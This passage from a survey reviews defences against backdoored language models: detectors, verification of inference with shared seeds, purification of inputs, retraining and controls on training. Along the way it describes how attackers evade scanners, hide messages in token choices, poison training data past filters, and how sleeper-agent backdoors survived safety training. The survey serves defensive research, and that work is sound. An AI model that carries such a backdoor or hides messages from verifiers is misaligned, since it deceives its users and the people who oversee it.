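The theorem offers little protection for a large neural network, because the network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. With billions of weights, the guarantee holds only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. The general procedure also takes exponential time, although a fast version exists for any class that a computer can efficiently learn from examples.

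Decision trees have an even faster defence when inputs are evenly distributed strings of bits. A tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf at depth k, reached after k checks, receives a fraction 2^-k of inputs. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most one input in 2^60. The depths of the leaves that x* reaches in the honest and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 60, or the backdoor would change too many inputs. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million, so the honest leaf is almost certainly shallower than 30 and the backdoored leaf deeper. A defender can therefore reject any input that takes 30 or more checks, with about one false alarm per million inputs.

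Christiano and colleagues prove that nothing similar works for every program of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The attacker uses a scrambled pseudorandom function as f and flips its answer at the trigger x* to make f*. Even someone who has the code and the trigger cannot tell which answer is right, because the original function's answers look random.

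This limits what any defence can guarantee, but it is not yet a practical attack, since Choudhary and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as still impractical. Kaneko points out that the attacker in the proof also chooses the function directly, which someone who can only poison training data never does.

The evidence for language models is experimental. Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose backdoor had a simple trigger. It also had a perfect score on a backdoor that the researchers had trained to evade detectors that read the model's internal activity.

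TrojAI tested linear probes, simple classifiers that read this internal activity. Their average score was 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the bad output immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when that output could come anywhere later. Training a probe requires examples of the trigger taking effect, a requirement that Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic.

*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a second model instead. Many systems already speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. A clean draft model cannot predict a backdoored reply, so an unusual number of rejections is a warning sign. The method may fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, and short, harmless replies cause many of its false alarms. It relies on a clean second model much as the watchdog relies on a specification.

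Attackers who know how these detectors work cannot always evade them. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that measures how strongly part of a prompt influences the model's first predictions. When an attacker trained the model to suppress that influence, the backdoor disappeared too, probably because it needs that influence to work. Khilar's attacker could evade the scanner without weakening the backdoor, probably because that scanner measures only a by-product of it.

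The researchers set the detector's alarm threshold using 50 clean prompts, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a service that handles a million clean prompts a day would get about 50,000 false alarms, so it would need a way to handle them with little effort, such as sending the flagged prompts to a different model.

### Recomputing the output

Deterministic encryption with unique ciphertexts stops a program from leaking through its output by allowing only one correct output for each input. Language models usually generate text partly at random. A company that runs a model for customers could exploit this randomness to hide that it is running a cheaper model than it advertises, or to send a hidden message by choosing among plausible words, as in the biased-ciphertext attack. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with the theft of a model's weights.

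*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this freedom with a shared seed, a number from which the provider and a verifier generate the same "random" values. At each step, the model scores every possible token. The program adds noise from the seed to each score and outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 5.0 and "Lyon" 4.0, and the noise is 0.2 and 1.5. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the correct output is "Lyon". If the provider outputs "Paris", the shortfall is 0.3. The verifier repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model and averages the shortfalls over many tokens.

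An exact comparison would be simpler, but it can fail because computers round numbers, and the order in which a busy server adds them can change the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs. According to *LLM-42* (2026), popular serving programs have since adopted modes that avoid this variation. In *EigenAI* (2026), 10,000 runs matched exactly on identical hardware, but different types of chip gave slightly different scores.

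*DiFR* found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the seed was shared, and the rest usually had only two or three alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to 4 bits per weight with an AUC above 0.999. The verifier can work faster than the provider because it processes the finished text all at once. Cryptographic proofs would give a stronger guarantee but are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

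The provider can still leak a small amount of data. If 20 token choices in every 1,000 are close enough that the provider can pick any of three tokens, it can hide about 32 bits in them. A 128-bit key would then leak in about 4,000 tokens, but leaking the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, would take about 4 trillion. The provider also must not control the seed. Otherwise it could try many seeds and keep one whose output carries the right message, just as a subverted encryption program does with random coins.

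This defence is the closest to its cryptographic original, since both remove a choice that outsiders cannot check. But the specification it enforces includes the declared weights, so, like the spot checks in *IMMACULATE*, it establishes only which model ran. Users need other evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### Rewording the input

A reverse firewall replaces a ciphertext with a random ciphertext of the same message. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a program that rewords each prompt to try to break any trigger while keeping the meaning. Reese and colleagues call the general approach input purification. Rewording can't match the exactness of the cryptographic version, because nobody can list all the sentences that mean the same as a given one or choose among them with equal probability.

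Measurements suggest that small changes to a prompt will often fail to stop a trigger from working. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three or more of the five tokens usually set it off, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving a trigger within the prompt made little difference, and that other words could also set off the backdoor.

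An attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect this would make the trigger harder to find by scanning, but it would presumably also make the trigger easier to break by rewording the input. Using both defences might therefore force the attacker to compromise between evading scanning and surviving rewording, though this is a conjecture.

Rewording a message cannot remove a trigger that is part of its meaning. If a model misbehaves towards people who are obsessed with Harry Potter, a faithful rewording of an obsessive fan's message will still trigger the misbehaviour. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on triggers spread over several turns of a conversation, and a program that handles one message at a time may miss part of such a trigger. Blocking known triggers does not solve the problem either, because, as Kaneko notes, an attacker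 whose trigger is a general rule can make a new one for every one the defender blocks.

The program that rewords prompts also requires more trust than a reverse firewall, because it reads every prompt and, if corrupt, can insert the trigger itself. It may well be another language model from an unknown source. Some inputs, such as computer code, account numbers and legal clauses, can't be changed much.

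For numerical inputs such as images, a defender can add random noise instead of rewording. According to Christiano and colleagues, the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proved that a defence similar to randomised smoothing works, but only for models that meet a smoothness assumption. The proof does not cover rewording.

### Retraining on clean data

Like the user of a self-guarding scheme, a model's owner may have trustworthy material, such as examples with correct answers, and can train the model further on it. But self-guarding works around the subverted program without changing it, whereas retraining has to change the model's internal workings. Because a backdoored model already answers most clean examples correctly, training on them may barely change the part that reacts to the trigger.

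*BackFlush* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of several types of trigger, including typing errors and repeated words, from 95–99% to under 1%. The defender did not need to know the trigger, and the model still predicted text well.

Other backdoors survive attempts to remove them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that Evan Hubinger and colleagues tried in 2024 to remove sleeper-agent behaviour with further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. All three failed, and the last made the backdoors harder to detect. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training weakened their backdoor in some image classifiers, but not reliably. Eggen and colleagues tried to remove theirs by deleting neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retraining. They also tried limiting extreme weights and adding noise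 to the weights. The backdoor survived unless the treatment ruined the model.

A defender who has the original clean model could instead use it to restore some of the backdoored model's weights. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights in which the scanner had found traces of the trigger, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The traces revealed the trigger but not where the model stored its response to it. Restoring every weight would remove the backdoor, but also everything else the model had learned since.

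Retraining can even do harm. *You Are the Trigger* mentions a backdoor whose trigger is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. A buyer who tested such a model, found it harmless and then fine-tuned it on clean data would activate the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee complete removal of a backdoor. Oblivious defence has guarantees for some simple functions, but it does not work by retraining the model.

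### Controlling how the model is made

The last approach is to keep attackers away from the model. Software makers sign their programs so that users can check that they have the version the maker released. This also works for a file of model weights, because changing a single weight changes the file's hash. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends signing the saved versions of a model during development and regularly checking the hash of the model that customers are using. This protects against attackers swapping in poisoned weights. The guarantee carries over fully from cryptography, provided the signing key is safe and nobody has subverted the hash function or signature check.

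A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is harmless. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from malicious behaviour the model has learned. Learned behaviour is already in the weights when they are signed, so the signature doesn't protect against it.

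Banerjee and Aarne therefore extend the controls back to training. They recommend that several people approve any change to the training data or any release of a new model, and that developers keep tamper-resistant logs of where data came from and how they processed it. Ideally, an auditor could use the logs to repeat the training and get the same weights. Checking training is much harder than checking a finished model, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A complete record could also be enormous. For a model with 5 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 10 terabytes, and copies from 100,000 training steps would take a million terabytes.

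Filtering training data is difficult because an attacker needs to poison so little of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also consider a much larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker could compensate by planting a thousand times as much poisoned text, or 287 million tokens, which is still 0.00029% of the data. This calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough to backdoor the larger model. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens.

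Attackers can also design poisoned data to get past filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which an AI judge failed to identify the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. They recommend keeping the filters secret from outsiders and dividing knowledge of them among separate teams. They also suggest planting known bad examples to check that the filters still work. However, secrecy slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

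Even partial control of production can limit the kind of backdoor an attacker can plant. If an auditor can repeat the training with random numbers the developer did not choose, and gets the same weights, then nobody has tampered with the random numbers or changed the weights directly. The attacker can then only use the training data, and Kaneko's theorem rules out cryptographic protection for a backdoor planted only through labels.
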